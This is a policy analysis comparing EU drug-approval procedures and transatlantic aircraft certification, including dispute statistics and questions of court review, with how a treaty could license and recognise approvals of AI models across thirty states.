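A drug with a single authorisation still reaches the thirty countries at different times. The best-known measure of these delays is the Patients W.A.I.T. survey, which the consultancy IQVIA runs for EFPIA, the European drug industry's trade association. It counts the days between a medicine's authorisation and when patients can obtain it, usually through public reimbursement. Germany has one of the shorter waits.

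The sponsor has an interest in what the survey finds, because long waits look like the fault of slow and stingy governments. Governments do cause some of the delay, but companies also decide where to launch first. Many governments set their prices partly by looking at what other countries pay, so a company has reason to start where prices are high and to hold back where an early low price would reduce what it can charge elsewhere. Germany's wait is also short partly because its rules generally require insurers to pay for a new drug from launch, with the price negotiated afterwards.

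EU legislators accept that innovative medicines are, in the words of the Council of the EU text, "often unevenly available across the Union", and that a patient's access depends on where the patient lives. Their remedy attaches supply duties to the single authorisation. Holders of central authorisations for protected medicines should make every effort to supply all member states. The new directive will also let a state ask for a medicine to be made available. According to Loyens & Loeff, states may use this mechanism from twelve months after entry into force, for medicines authorised after that date. The duty is limited, since it must not threaten the company's finances, and a company does not breach it if causes outside its control make supply impossible.

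For AI models the gap would have different causes. An online service needs no reimbursement decision, so a developer could launch it in thirty countries as soon as it was approved. But the developer could also leave out countries where it expected little revenue or feared liability, or its home government could stop exports, as the US government did with Anthropic's models in June. A small state that gives up its own decision on entry in exchange for access would be wise to have that access guaranteed in the treaty. The EU's medicines rules had no general duty to provide access for three decades, and the current duty mostly requires only best efforts.

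### Trials at home, sales in common

In the EU medicines system, countries decide separately on clinical trials before the EU makes a common decision on marketing. An international training licence followed by national market entry would reverse this order, with the common decision coming first. Before a company can apply for a marketing authorisation, it has to test the drug on people, normally in three phases that run from a few healthy volunteers to a large group of patients. Each country, rather than the Agency, decides whether to allow a trial on its territory, although companies now apply through a shared EU portal and one state leads the scientific assessment for the others.

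The EU leaves the approval of trials to individual states but approves marketing centrally, because the two decisions differ in who is at risk and how much evidence is available. A trial mainly endangers its volunteers, in hospitals that their own government supervises, so other countries have little reason to demand a vote on it. By the time a company applies to market the medicine, it has the full results and every country needs the same answer from them, so thirty separate assessments would waste a great deal of scarce expertise.

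There is a case for reversing the order for AI, because a training run in one country can harm people in the others if somebody steals the weights, or if the developer uses the model internally and loses control of it. The other states therefore have a direct interest in the decision to train that they don't have in a Danish trial of a blood-pressure pill.

The timing of the evidence, however, favours a single international approval for deployment. A drug exists before its first trial, and the trials produce the evidence about it, whereas a training run produces the model itself. An international body that decided only before training would therefore pool the states' expertise when there was no model to examine. The finished model and its test results would then go to thirty national authorities, many of which have nobody able to interpret them. The centralised procedure exists to avoid this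 duplication. National decisions on market entry have other advantages, such as attention to local language and law, but they would have to be justified on those grounds, not by the medicines example.

Refusal also removes less of the danger from a trained model than from a drug. When the Commission refuses a drug, the company stops selling it or never starts, and the unsold tablets harm nobody. A company can still run its model internally after thirty states have refused it, and thieves can still copy it.

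## Accepting another state's approval: the EU's mutual recognition and decentralised procedures

The European Commission's single authorisation covers mainly new and advanced drugs. Most applications to sell a medicine in the EU, chiefly for generics, go to national authorities instead. When a company wants to sell one of these medicines in several countries, each country issues its own authorisation but must accept another's assessment. National authorities completed 10,392 of these procedures between 2006 and 2013, about 1,300 a year (Ebbers, Langedijk and colleagues, 2015, *An analysis of marketing authorisation applications*).

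### One state assesses, the others accept

Mutual recognition comes from trade in ordinary goods. In 1979 the Court of Justice ruled that Germany could not keep out a French blackcurrant liqueur, Cassis de Dijon, just because it contained less alcohol than German law required. In general, a product lawfully on sale in one member state should be free to enter the others. A government that lets in a foreign drug on that basis, however, relies on a foreign agency to protect its patients' lives. EU legislators therefore created a procedure that lets the accepting states see the evidence and object before the drug arrives.

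The 2001 medicines directive sets out the rules in its chapter *Mutual recognition procedure and decentralised procedure*. Mutual recognition applies when one state has already approved the drug. The company sends an identical file to every other state where it wants to sell and asks the approving state to be the reference state. The reference state has 90 days to write or update its assessment report, which it sends to the other states with the approved prescribing information, labels and patient leaflet. Those states have 90 days to approve the documents and 30 more to issue their own authorisations, so an undisputed case takes at most 210 days.

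The decentralised procedure is for a drug that no state has approved yet. The company applies to all the states concerned at once and picks a reference state, which has 120 days to draft the assessment. The other states can discuss the assessment with the reference state while it is still a draft. The remaining steps take 90 and 30 days, as in mutual recognition, which makes 240 days in all. The law paper *From Integration to Exclusion* (Röttger-Wirtz and Eliantonio, 2019) quotes Michal Bobek, then an adviser to the Court of Justice, who likened the decentralised procedure to cooking with friends and mutual recognition to sharing meals already prepared.

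Companies cannot avoid either procedure by filing separate national applications, but they do choose the reference state and the other states they apply to. A company can therefore look for an agency it expects to be quick or sympathetic. Ebbers and colleagues found that five countries (the Netherlands, Germany, Denmark, the UK and Sweden) had acted as reference state for 69% of the authorisations in the agencies' shared index. Some of that concentration surely reflects experience. Far fewer governments could lead the assessment of a frontier model, and a developer's choice among them would matter more because twenty-nine other states would be relying on the chosen government's assessment.

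The reference state can also end the procedure for everyone. According to 2016 guidance cited by Röttger-Wirtz and Eliantonio, if it concludes against approval, the other states must refuse too, even if some of them wanted the drug. A company can withdraw and try again with a different reference state, but a government cannot. Under an AI treaty with this rule, a cautious regulator in one country could keep a model out of another country that wanted it for its schools or clinics.

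### The only permitted reason for refusing

A state that receives a favourable assessment may reject it only because of a "potential serious risk to public health". The Court of Justice enforced this limit in 2008, in a case brought by the Dutch company Synthon. Denmark had approved Synthon's version of the antidepressant paroxetine, and the UK refused to recognise the approval because the product contained a different salt of the drug from the original. The Court ruled that the UK could not refuse on that basis.

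The directive does not define the phrase, so the Commission defined it in its *Guideline on the definition of a potential serious risk to public health* (2006). Such a risk exists when there is a significant probability that a serious hazard from the medicine, in its proposed use, will affect public health. A hazard is serious if it could kill or endanger life, put someone in hospital or keep them there longer, or cause lasting disability or a birth defect.

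The same guideline widens this ground considerably by tying the risk to the overall balance between a drug's benefits and its dangers. A state may object that the trials do not support the claimed benefit, or that the maker of a generic has not shown that the drug matches the original. It may also object that the labelling does not address a safety problem, that factory controls could let through a major defect, or that the leaflet would mislead patients. An ineffective drug can therefore count as a serious risk even if it is harmless, presumably because patients who take it go without one that works.

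Differences in national administrative rules, national scientific requirements or domestic policy do not justify a refusal by themselves. Nor does a company's departure from an EU scientific guideline, unless it creates a risk that meets the definition. A state also cannot object on the ground that it could have improved on the first assessment. It must give scientific reasons why the proposed approval is dangerous. The burden of proof therefore shifts from the company, which has to convince the first agency that examines the drug, to any later agency that objects, which has to convince the other agencies.

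The Commission allows an objecting state to rely on what it already knows about a substance, and on risks specific to its own territory, even if neither appears in the company's file. A similar rule for AI would let Ethiopia cite a failure that its examiners had found in Amharic, or let a state with outdated hospital computers cite their exposure to attack.

In the guideline, the justification for such a narrow ground for refusal is that EU law has fully harmonised the standards for quality, safety and efficacy, so an approval in one state should normally be good enough for the rest. Thirty governments that signed an AI treaty might have no such shared standards. If they copied the ground for refusal without first agreeing on the tests, a state with demanding requirements would have to admit models that had passed much easier tests, unless it could prove a serious danger. The governments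 would also have to decide which harms count, because "public health" covers help with a pathogen but probably not persuasive political messages sent to voters.

### One objection among ten states

Suppose a company has made a generic blood-pressure tablet and applies to ten states through the decentralised procedure, with the Netherlands as the reference state. Eight of the other nine accept the Dutch draft, but the Portuguese agency does not. The company tested the tablet on volunteers who had fasted, but most patients will take it with breakfast, and food may change how much of the drug reaches the blood. The agency argues that nobody has shown that the generic matches the original. The table gives the latest day for each step if the dispute goes through every step and the clock never stops.

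| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The company files valid applications in all ten states |
| 120 | The Netherlands circulates its draft assessment |
| 210 | Eight states approve it, and Portugal objects with detailed reasons |
| 270 | The coordination group runs out of time to reach agreement |
| 330 | The Agency's expert committee adopts an opinion |
| 345 | The Agency sends the opinion to the Commission and the states |
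| 360 | The Commission drafts a decision |
| 382 | The states finish commenting on the draft |
| 397 | The Commission takes its final decision |
| 427 | All ten states bring their national decisions into line |

Without the objection, the ten states would have finished by day 240, so a full dispute takes 187 days longer.

The coordination group, which takes over at day 210, has one representative from each member state and meets monthly at the Agency's offices. The ten states must do their best to agree by consensus within 60 days, and the company may present its case orally or in writing. Portugal might drop its objection if the company supplied more data, or if the leaflet told patients to take the tablet on an empty stomach. The other nine might also agree with Portugal and refuse the drug.

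If the group fails to agree, the case goes to the Agency's expert committee, which also assesses drugs for a single authorisation. The committee has 60 days to give a reasoned opinion. If the company requests a re-examination, it has up to 60 days to submit detailed grounds, and the committee then has 60 days to reconsider. The Commission then adopts a decision through the standing committee of national officials, as it does for centrally authorised drugs. The decision binds Portugal and the nine other states, and they have 30 days to comply.

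Patients in the nine approving states may get the tablet before that, because once the coordination group has failed to agree, the company can ask those states to authorise it without waiting for the arbitration. Spaniards could then be taking it for several months while the experts decide whether the company has tested it properly. The committee and the Commission can make the nine states revoke their authorisations, make Portugal authorise a tablet that its own agency considers badly tested, or make all ten states change the terms of use.

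By objecting, Portugal therefore gets a delay and a hearing, but no right to opt out of the result. It also puts the drug's approval in the other nine countries at risk. Objecting does little for a government that only wants different rules at home, but it protects patients in every country involved if the government has found a real defect. After authorisation, each state can temporarily suspend the drug on its own territory in an emergency, as it can with centrally authorised drugs.

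An online AI model could go through the same steps, because its developer can switch off access in nine countries if the decision goes against the model. This would not work for published weights, because revoking approval would not retrieve the copies. An interim approval, which EU law allows for medicines, would in effect be final for weights, so a treaty would have to forbid publication until any dispute had ended.

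### Twenty years without a binding decision

The procedure became binding only after the states had tried a weaker version for years. The European Community, the forerunner of the EU, first set up a form of mutual recognition for medicines in a 1975 directive. A company with an approval in one country could ask at least five others to extend it, and a 1983 directive lowered the minimum to two. The other states had to take the first approval into account, but they could object within 120 days. A committee of national experts then gave an opinion, which each state could choose whether to follow.

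By most accounts, at least one state objected to almost every application. Objecting let an agency keep control of its own market at no risk, because it could ignore an unfavourable opinion. A company that used the procedure had to answer several agencies' questions and might still get different decisions from them, so many companies preferred to file separately in each country. In 1987 the Community required states to consult the committee before approving biotechnology products, but the committee's opinions were still not binding. Röttger-Wirtz and Eliantonio write that mutual recognition without a coordinating procedure "had proven futile".

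The Community was meanwhile trying to complete its single market, in which goods would cross borders without fresh national checks, but medicines were an exception. In 1993 it adopted laws, effective from 1995, that moved some products to a single authorisation and made the outcome of arbitration binding for the others. From 1998 a company with an approval in one state had to use mutual recognition to sell the medicine elsewhere in the EU.

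The disagreements continued at first despite binding arbitration. A company facing an objection could withdraw its application from the objecting state and keep its other approvals, and in the early years many did. In 2004 the EU gave the coordination group a formal place in the directive and created the decentralised procedure, which involves the other states before any state has committed to an approval. The Commission's guideline followed two years later, and its stated aims included limiting the number and variety of objections.

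The 1975 arrangement closely resembles what António Guterres and his envoy have in mind for AI, with comparable assessments that each government may use as it likes. The experience with medicines suggests that a developer should not expect thirty governments to reach the same decision under such a system, however good the shared evidence is. A government without examiners would still be better off with a foreign report than with none, and Guterres has not promised developers a common approval.

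### How often states objected from 2006 to 2013

Ebbers and colleagues studied all 10,392 mutual recognition and decentralised procedures that finished between January 2006 and December 2013, and found that 377 (3.6%) led to a dispute in the coordination group. From 2006 to 2013, the share fell from 14.5% to 1.6% and the number of disputes a year fell from 86 to 20, even though the number of procedures roughly doubled. Several of the researchers worked at Utrecht University, two of them also at the Dutch medicines agency.

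Mutual recognition led to disputes in 8.6% of cases, compared with 1.8% under the decentralised procedure. Ebbers and colleagues suggest that a reference state is more reluctant to change prescribing information it has already approved. A company that does not yet have an approval to protect may also find it easier to withdraw and apply again with different claims.

Between 2006 and 2013 the dispute rate fell within each procedure, from 15.5% to 2.9% for mutual recognition and from 5.3% to 1.3% for the decentralised procedure, according to the yearly figures in Ebbers and colleagues. Companies also moved from mutual recognition to the decentralised procedure, which made up about 10% of cases in 2006 and 84% in 2013, but this shift doesn't account for the whole decline. With the 2006 mix of procedures, the overall rate in 2013 would still have been below 3%.

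The subjects of the disputes are harder to reconcile with the phrase "serious risk to public health". The table gives the main objection in each case and the number of applications that the authorities then refused or the company withdrew.

| Main objection | Disputes | Applications that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Balance of benefit and risk | 83 | 8 (10%) |
| Design of the clinical studies | 64 | 21 (33%) |
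| Equivalence to the original drug | 64 | 21 (33%) |
| Wording and administrative matters | 40 | 2 (5%) |
| Quality and manufacture | 38 | 3 (8%) |
| Several objections of different kinds | 88 | 15 (17%) |
| All disputes | 377 | 70 (19%) |

Thirty disputes were mainly about the wording of the prescribing information and ten about administrative points, including the patient leaflet. Some agencies evidently used the public-health ground to reopen matters that would rarely lead to hospital admission. Ebbers and colleagues also say that it remained unclear what counted as a serious risk, despite the guideline.

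Objections to method succeeded most often. When another state questioned the design of the trials or the proof of equivalence, a third of the applications failed, whereas none failed in the 19 disputes that were purely about safety. In those disputes the states may have agreed on a warning or a restriction instead, which the study did not track. For AI models, this suggests that treaty drafters should expect most of the productive arguments to be about evaluations, such as whether the testers tried hard enough to draw out a dangerous ability or tested the version that users will get.

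The states settled 272 of the disputes among themselves, approving the drug in 239 cases. The other 105 went to the Agency's committee, which recommended approval in 68 and refusal in 37. In total, 307 of the 377 disputed drugs, or 81%, gained approval. An objecting state therefore usually had to accept the drug, though sometimes on narrower terms than the company had asked for. The other 70 drugs were refused or withdrawn after an objection, although the reference state had been ready to approve all of them and had already approved 41. These cases best justify keeping a right to object, because a system that copied the first approval would probably have spread those drugs to every country on the list.

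Outcomes also varied with the reference state. When Denmark led the assessment, 29 of 54 disputed applications failed, compared with none of 37 when Sweden led. Differences in companies and products, which Ebbers and colleagues could not adjust for, may explain part of the gap. Even so, the gap is a reason for caution about mutual recognition's presumption that every agency's assessment deserves about the same trust.

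The 3.6% understates how often states disagreed, because a company that expected an objection could withdraw before a dispute began. To estimate how often this happened, Ebbers and colleagues surveyed 58 companies. Sixteen replied, reporting on 208 procedures. About 11% of these had failed before any dispute, and in 10% the company had withdrawn its application in at least one state, mostly for reasons other than safety. The sample is small, and the generic manufacturers' association declined to take part, although generics made up 78% of all the procedures. Disputes may have fallen because agencies and companies learned what the others would accept, or because companies learned which states to avoid, and the data cannot fully separate these explanations.

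The comparison with the years before 1995 also needs care. Objections were nearly universal then, and the dispute rate later fell to a few per cent. By that time, however, many of the hardest products had moved to the single authorisation, and regulators already knew the active substance in most of the rest. Applications with a full set of new data led to a dispute in 10.5% of cases, against 3.1% for generics. A frontier model has more in common with the first group, so if any of these figures is a guide to AI, it is the 10.5%, although that rate came from agencies with decades of shared practice.

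The reform that the EU published this month keeps both procedures but changes their timing. Loyens & Loeff explain that a new directive replaces the one from 2001, and each state has to write it into national law. Mondaq's *EU regulatory reform for medicinal products*, which predates the final text, says that the other states will have 60 days instead of 90 to approve the reference state's assessment. RAPS's *Euro Convergence EU pharmaceutical overhaul brings challenges, hope for better regulation* cites Marta Marcelino of the Portuguese medicines agency, who chairs the coordination group, as saying that authorities will not accept a mutual recognition application in the first year after a national approval unless certain conditions apply. This will probably push companies planning to enter several markets towards the decentralised procedure, where disputes have been rarer.

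### Which court can hear a complaint

When one agency acts on another's assessment, someone who thinks the assessment is wrong may have nowhere to challenge it. Röttger-Wirtz and Eliantonio say this happens because agencies from different countries make these decisions together, but each court reviews only the acts of its own legal system.

Suppose that Portugal had not objected to the blood-pressure tablet, and that a Portuguese consumer association believes the Dutch agency misread the trial. The association can challenge the Portuguese authorisation in a Portuguese court, but that court cannot review the Dutch assessment report on which the authorisation rests, because the report belongs to another country's legal system. A Dutch court may well treat the report as a preparatory step that nobody can challenge separately. In 1992 the Court of Justice held in Borelli, a case brought by an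 Italian olive oil producer, that national courts must hear challenges to a preparatory act that binds the authority taking the final decision. Röttger-Wirtz and Eliantonio think a court is unlikely to apply this ruling to an assessment report.

If Portugal objects and the coordination group settles the matter, the outcome is harder to challenge in court. National courts cannot readily review what the group did because it is not a national authority. It also does not seem to be an EU body whose acts people can challenge directly in the EU courts. The group issues no formal decision, and the reference state only records that the states have agreed. A company that believes the group broke the rules can contest the national refusal that follows, but the national court may be unable to examine the group's fault. Röttger-Wirtz and Eliantonio suggest that a national court might be able to ask the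 Court of Justice about the group's actions, because the Court has accepted such questions about other bodies set up to implement EU law.

Access to a court is clearest when the states fail to agree. The Commission then takes a decision, which the company can challenge in the EU courts, and the judges can also examine the expert committee's opinion. In 2019, in a related type of medicines review, the Court of Justice annulled a Commission decision because the committee had appointed a rapporteur who was not sufficiently impartial. Competitors and consumer associations usually cannot bring such a case because they would have to show that the decision concerns them individually. They have to challenge the national authorisation in a national court and persuade that court to refer a question to the Court of Justice.

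A company's legal protection thus depends on whether ten agencies agree, which it cannot control. The Court of Justice narrowed the gap slightly in 2018, after the drug company Astellas challenged Finland's approval of a rival's generic through the decentralised procedure. Astellas argued that its trial data were still protected from use by competitors. The Court held that a Finnish court could check when the protection period had begun, although the Finnish agency could not reopen the question. But the Finnish court could not decide whether another state had been right to approve the original drug.

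Röttger-Wirtz and Eliantonio would like a court in one member state to be able to ask a court in another whether an assessment made there was lawful, though they concede that this is politically implausible. The alternative is for courts to review foreign decisions themselves, as the French Council of State did in 1999 with a German entry in the database that European border police share. But a French court cannot annul a German act, only disregard it in the case before it, so the same act could be valid for one person and not for another.

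Thirty states linked only by an AI treaty would start without a shared court like the Court of Justice, where Europeans can send some of these questions. If a Kenyan consumer group thought British examiners had missed a dangerous flaw in a model, it could sue over Kenya's approval, but the Kenyan judges would be given a report written under British law and based on tests they could not repeat. The drafters could require the state that leads an assessment to hear complaints from people in every state that relies on it. Or they could let each receiving state's courts examine the report, but then thirty courts could reach different conclusions about the same tests, and the developer would lose much of the benefit of recognition.

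## Validating a foreign certificate: how aviation authorities approve each other's aircraft

Each aviation authority decides whether aircraft of a foreign design may go on its own register, usually by validating the certificate another authority has issued. (Within the EU, a single agency does this for all member states.) No one can overrule an aviation authority that refuses, whereas EU law obliges medicines agencies to accept each other's assessments, and the Commission can overrule an agency that doesn't. Thirty states linked only by an AI treaty would be closer to the position of the aviation authorities than to that of the EU's medicines agencies.

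### One approval for the design, another for each aircraft

An airliner needs two approvals before it can carry passengers. The first is a type certificate, which approves a design, such as the Airbus A350. An aviation authority grants it after checking the design against a detailed code that covers matters such as wing strength and how quickly passengers can get out. The second is a certificate of airworthiness, which approves an individual aircraft. The state that registers the aircraft issues this certificate once officials are satisfied that the aircraft matches the approved design and is fit to fly. An airline with twenty A350s depends on one type certificate and holds twenty certificates of airworthiness.

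States treat these two approvals differently when they come from abroad. The rules rest on ICAO's *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (2000), signed in Chicago in December 1944. Article 33, quoted by Sofema, an aviation training company, requires states to recognise a certificate of airworthiness from the state that registered the aircraft, provided that the requirements behind it are "equal to or above the minimum standards" set under the convention. An airliner registered in Japan can therefore land in Nairobi without Kenyan engineers examining it first.

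The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets minimum airworthiness standards and audits how well governments oversee aviation, but it certifies no aircraft. In the foreword to the standards, ICAO leaves national authorities to apply them and describes them as the basis for recognising certificates when one state's aircraft fly into or over another's territory. The duty to recognise certificates therefore covers visiting aircraft. If a Kenyan airline buys a foreign-built aircraft and registers it at home, Kenya has to issue the certificate of airworthiness itself. It will normally do so only for a design it has approved, and the Chicago Convention does not oblige it to accept the type certificate issued by the manufacturer's home state.

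In the summer of 2026 an Air China C919, an airliner made by the Chinese state company COMAC, flew from Beijing to Ulaanbaatar. It was the model's first international commercial flight, according to Boursorama's *Avion C919*. The route probably does not confirm that a foreign authority has judged the aircraft safe enough for its skies, although Saeedi (2026) treats it that way in *Beyond Mongolia*. The aircraft flew under a Chinese certificate of airworthiness, which Mongolia has to recognise if China's requirements meet ICAO's minimum. Mongolian officials would have to judge the design itself if a Mongolian airline wanted to register a C919.

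### How Europe and the United States divide the work

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) are the world's two largest certification regulators, according to Aviation Today's *EASA, FAA Further Reduce Certification Duplication* (2017). They validate each other's certificates under a joint rulebook, EASA's *Technical Implementation Procedures For Airworthiness and Environmental Certification*. Revision 7, the current version, took effect in November 2023 and was amended in June 2025, according to the FAA's *US-EU Safety Agreement*.

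The designer's home authority certifies a product and the authority across the Atlantic validates it. Europe's EASA certifies a new Airbus and the US FAA validates it, while the reverse applies to a Boeing. Each must give the other's certification the same validity as one made under its own law. The manufacturer applies for validation through its home authority, which checks the file and passes it on.

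EU medicines law presumes that every state applies the same standard, but the FAA and EASA do not presume this of each other. EASA's engineers check an Airbus against both European and American requirements, and EASA then certifies to the FAA in writing that the aircraft meets the American ones. This lets the United States keep its own requirements while relying on European engineers to apply them.

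The validating authority's level of scrutiny depends on the type of project. It accepts most repairs, ordinary replacement parts and many design changes without issuing its own approval. Anything that needs a new certificate is either "basic" or "non-basic". For a basic project, the validating authority checks that the file is complete, accepts the home authority's statement and issues the certificate, without doing any technical work. Under Revision 7 it has 20 working days to do this for a type certificate and 15 for a design change, the same limits as in the FAA's *Country Specific Steps to Obtain EASA Type Certificate* (2019), which follows the previous revision. The 2019 guide also allows the home authority 30 working days to prepare the file, so an American propeller maker could wait up to ten weeks for European approval.

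Very few products qualify for the 20 days. All applications to validate a type certificate are non-basic, except those for piston engines and propellers, so a new airliner never qualifies. Even applications for piston engines and propellers become non-basic if they need a new exemption or special condition (a requirement that an authority writes for a feature its code did not foresee). EASA wrote in its *FAQ n.104937* (2019) that it had not committed to finishing non-basic projects within 90 days.

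Design changes become non-basic for several reasons, including new technology or a method of proving compliance that the two authorities have not agreed on before. Technology counts as new only if the whole validating authority lacks experience of it, so engineers unfamiliar with a system cannot review it more closely on the ground that it is new if their colleagues have already approved one.

The home authority decides whether a project is basic. If the FAA suspects that EASA has wrongly classed a project as basic, the FAA must still treat it as basic and can only mark it for a later audit.

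For a new Airbus, the FAA acknowledges the application within 10 working days and asks for anything missing within 30. Its engineers meet the designers, normally with EASA present, to learn how the aircraft works and how Airbus plans to prove that it complies. The FAA then writes a work plan listing the areas it will examine, which may include only those that made the project non-basic. EASA alone checks everything else. FAA engineers need their managers' approval to widen the plan, and EASA is supposed to challenge any item outside the agreed criteria. FAA pilots normally fly a new model to get to know it, but may not use those flights to repeat EASA's tests. Once the FAA has completed the work in its plan, EASA signs its statement of compliance and the FAA issues an American type certificate.

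Airbus can also ask both authorities to review the aircraft at the same time, so that it learns about American requirements while design changes are still fairly cheap. If it waits until EASA has nearly finished, it may have to alter or retest a completed aircraft.

### Safety emphasis items and disputes

Each authority publishes a list of safety emphasis items, which are subjects it wants to review itself. A design change that affects one of them is non-basic. An authority may list a subject because the rule covering it is new and either side has little experience with it, or because the two sides interpret a rule differently enough to affect safety. It may also list subjects that it identified through risk analysis, or those where it is already acting on a known danger.

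The FAA's list for European airliners, last revised in May 2025, includes large glass installations in the cabin. EASA allows some glass particles to fly off in impact tests, whereas the FAA allows none. The list also includes exit signs that glow after absorbing light from the cabin lamps. American rules require "self illuminated" signs, which the FAA interprets to mean that the energy source must be inside the sign. EASA has allowed the glowing signs as equally safe, but the FAA cannot certify them under its current regulations.

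EASA's list for American airliners, revised in December 2025 (EASA, 2025), includes a rule that EASA and the FAA word identically but interpret differently. The rule requires the cockpit to indicate the position of the flaps and similar devices on the wings. An accident investigation revealed that the FAA had accepted the position of the pilot's lever as sufficient indication. EASA wants the indicator to show the actual position of the devices, because it may not match the lever's.

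The FAA and EASA want their lists to get shorter. When the validating authority is confident that the other will correctly apply one of the validating authority's special requirements, it can move that item to a second part of its list, which does not trigger closer review. The FAA moved cockpit touch screens there in October 2023, but EASA still keeps them in the first part. Both authorities also add items as designers try new things. In their 2025 revisions, the FAA added the flammability of 3D-printed parts and EASA added multicore processors.

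An aircraft manufacturer can read these lists before it designs anything. Medicines companies have less warning, because any member state may raise any subject it can connect to a serious risk to public health.

If the FAA and EASA project managers disagree, they refer the question up through each level of management to the Certification Oversight Board, which is made up of senior certification officials from both sides. Disputes about the meaning of a rule are simpler because the authority whose rule it is decides. For example, the FAA decides what "self illuminated" means, even for an aircraft designed in France. The FAA and EASA can also take a recurring problem to a group that includes the Canadian and Brazilian authorities, which tries to find a common approach and records the differences if it can't.

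The rules provide no arbitrator, so nobody outside the United States can order the FAA to certify an Airbus. In practice, the manufacturer must either meet the FAA's extra requirement or give up the US market.

### How the authorities keep confidence in each other

The rulebook is based on an agreement between the United States and the EU, one of many bilateral aviation safety agreements. Before using it, the FAA and EASA had to determine that their certification systems were "sufficiently compatible in structure and performance". Each must tell the other about significant changes to its legal duties, organisation or standards, or to the tasks it delegates to industry. Such changes can lead to a review of the rulebook.

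Each authority also audits the other's work after approval. The FAA can select a sample of projects that EASA classed as basic, ask for the complete files and check them at its own offices. Every year it also audits a sample of the approvals it accepts without issuing a certificate. Officials can use the results to change the lists or train staff, but they can reopen an existing approval only if they find an unsafe condition or a breach of the environmental rules. The authorities may also sit in on each other's internal quality audits.

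They record the resources they spend on validation, including working hours and flight-test hours on non-basic projects, and the oversight board reviews the figures each year with the aim of reducing them. EASA (2018) published a joint roadmap for cutting validation effort by 2022. A regulator that spends less time on the other's aircraft has more time for its own, but fewer chances to notice that the other's standards have slipped. According to Sofema (2026), EASA's approach to Boeing has been closer to "trust but verify" since the 737 MAX accidents, and a dispute over Gulfstream business jets has since strained relations between the United States and Canada.

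Either side can suspend its acceptance of the other's findings, or end the agreement by giving notice. An agreement can also allow a narrower suspension. What appears to be an earlier version of the rulebook, on EASA's site, had a procedure for suspending acceptance of findings from a single EU member state's aviation authority, so that a problem in one country need not stop work with the others.

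Authorities can also gain confidence in a foreign aircraft by taking part in its original certification. Hong Kong's aviation department has taken part in certifying Chinese airliners since 2007, and in October 2026 its director-general attended the first certification meeting for the C929, a long-range Chinese jet, according to The Standard's *HK aviation chief joins first C929 aircraft type certification meeting in Shanghai* (2026). By the time the C929 is ready, Hong Kong's engineers will have seen much of the evidence themselves.

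### Without an agreement, and with a weaker one

Many countries have no airworthiness agreement with the United States. ARSA's *FAA, EASA Publish TIP 7 & Update AIR Contacts*, from a trade association for aircraft repair stations, quotes the FAA as saying that it signs these agreements only with countries that have aircraft to export to the United States. American regulations provide for validating a foreign design only if the United States has an agreement with the country it comes from. A manufacturer in any other country would in principle have to persuade the FAA to certify the design itself, with no foreign findings to build on. Europe's rules are a little more flexible. EASA certified the Sukhoi Superjet, a Russian regional jet, in 2012 even though the EU had no aviation safety agreement with Russia, but EASA's own team had to examine the aircraft.

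The C919 is a test of how much an agreement helps when the authorities have little experience of each other, since China has agreements with both the EU and the United States. According to AvioRadar, the EU–China agreement has been in force since 2020, and China certified the aircraft in September 2022. Florian Guillermet, EASA's executive director, told a French magazine in April 2025 that EASA should certify it "within three to six years", as the South China Morning Post (2025) reported. That points to 2028 to 2031, more than five years after China's approval. Boursorama gives his estimate as two to five years.

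By July 2026 European pilots were finishing months of C919 test flights in Shanghai, deliberately stalling and spinning the aircraft and gathering data to check against EASA's specifications. According to two unnamed sources cited in *EU test pilots find ‘no major hardware risks’ with China’s C919 jet* (Chen, 2026), the pilots had found no major hardware risks, but certification was not imminent. Flight tests are part of the third of EASA's four certification steps. The C919 had neither European nor American approval when it first flew to Mongolia.

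EASA has kept technicians and pilots in Shanghai almost permanently, according to Air Data News. FAA pilots fly a new Airbus only to get to know it, because the FAA relies on EASA's tests. EASA is evidently not ready to rely as much on China's tests, although the two have an agreement that allows for validation. This may be partly because a certificate covers more than a design. Saeedi argues that regulators also judge how a factory controls quality, how mechanics learn to maintain the aircraft and whether the manufacturer reports problems honestly, and they can only learn these things over years.

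Politics also affects validation. COMAC has largely avoided applying to the FAA while relations between Washington and Beijing are strained, according to Air Data News. Its smaller regional jet entered service in 2016 but still had no FAA certificate in March 2024 (Fortune, 2024).

Other governments have been quicker to accept Chinese approvals. AviTrader (2025) reports that airlines in Indonesia, Vietnam and Laos fly the regional jet because their regulators accept Chinese certification. Most international airlines, however, will not consider a new model without a certificate from EASA or the FAA. *China’s C919 on Malaysia Airlines’ radar, but Western certification preferred* (Chen, 2026) reports that an executive at Malaysia Airlines' parent group said Western certification would improve the C919's prospects. Airlines thus rely on two foreign regulators that have no power over them. Hospitals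 and banks in a country without AI examiners might also wait for a foreign approval they trust, even after their own government has approved a model.

### What would correspond for an AI model

The closest aviation equivalent of a training licence is probably EASA's approval of a design organisation, which covers a company's staff, procedures and internal checks. The FAA recognises this system, but an approved company still needs a type certificate for each new aircraft. The table lists the aviation counterparts of the other elements.

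| Aviation | AI model |
|---|---|
| ICAO's minimum standards | Minimum safety tests set by the treaty |
| Type certificate | Approval of the finished model's weights |
| Certificate of airworthiness | Approval of one service built on the model, with its system prompt and tools |
| Home authority that certifies | The international body, or the developer's home state |
| Basic project | An update that adds no significant capability |
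| Safety emphasis item | A subject that a state reserves for its own tests, such as refusals in Amharic |
| Audit after approval | Repeating a sample of another authority's tests |

Under this design, Ethiopia would publish its items in advance, the body would run all the other tests, and Ethiopian examiners would spend their time on Amharic. A common certifier would also require much less negotiation, because each state would settle terms only with the international body. Thirty states that relied on each other in pairs would need 435 bilateral agreements.

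A rule like Article 33 would work poorly for AI. In aviation it covers visiting aircraft, while airlines normally register their fleets in the country where they are based and so come under that country's own approval. An AI company can serve users in Nairobi from a data centre in another country, so nearly every model used in Kenya would count as visiting. If Kenya had to recognise the approval of the state where the servers stood, it would rarely get to use its own. The treaty would have to base national approval on where the users are.

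Classifying changes as "basic" carries more risk for AI than for aircraft. Developers change online models often. If states accepted basic updates without review, as the FAA and EASA accept basic design changes, most updates would reach users in all thirty states after a decision by only one authority. If that authority had misclassified an update, an audit might not find the mistake until weeks later.

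The length of validation would also be a problem, since a review like the C919's would outlast several generations of models. A new frontier model's abilities are new by definition, so under aviation's criteria it would always be non-basic and have no deadline. The treaty could set a deadline, but examiners would then have to approve some models before they had finished testing.

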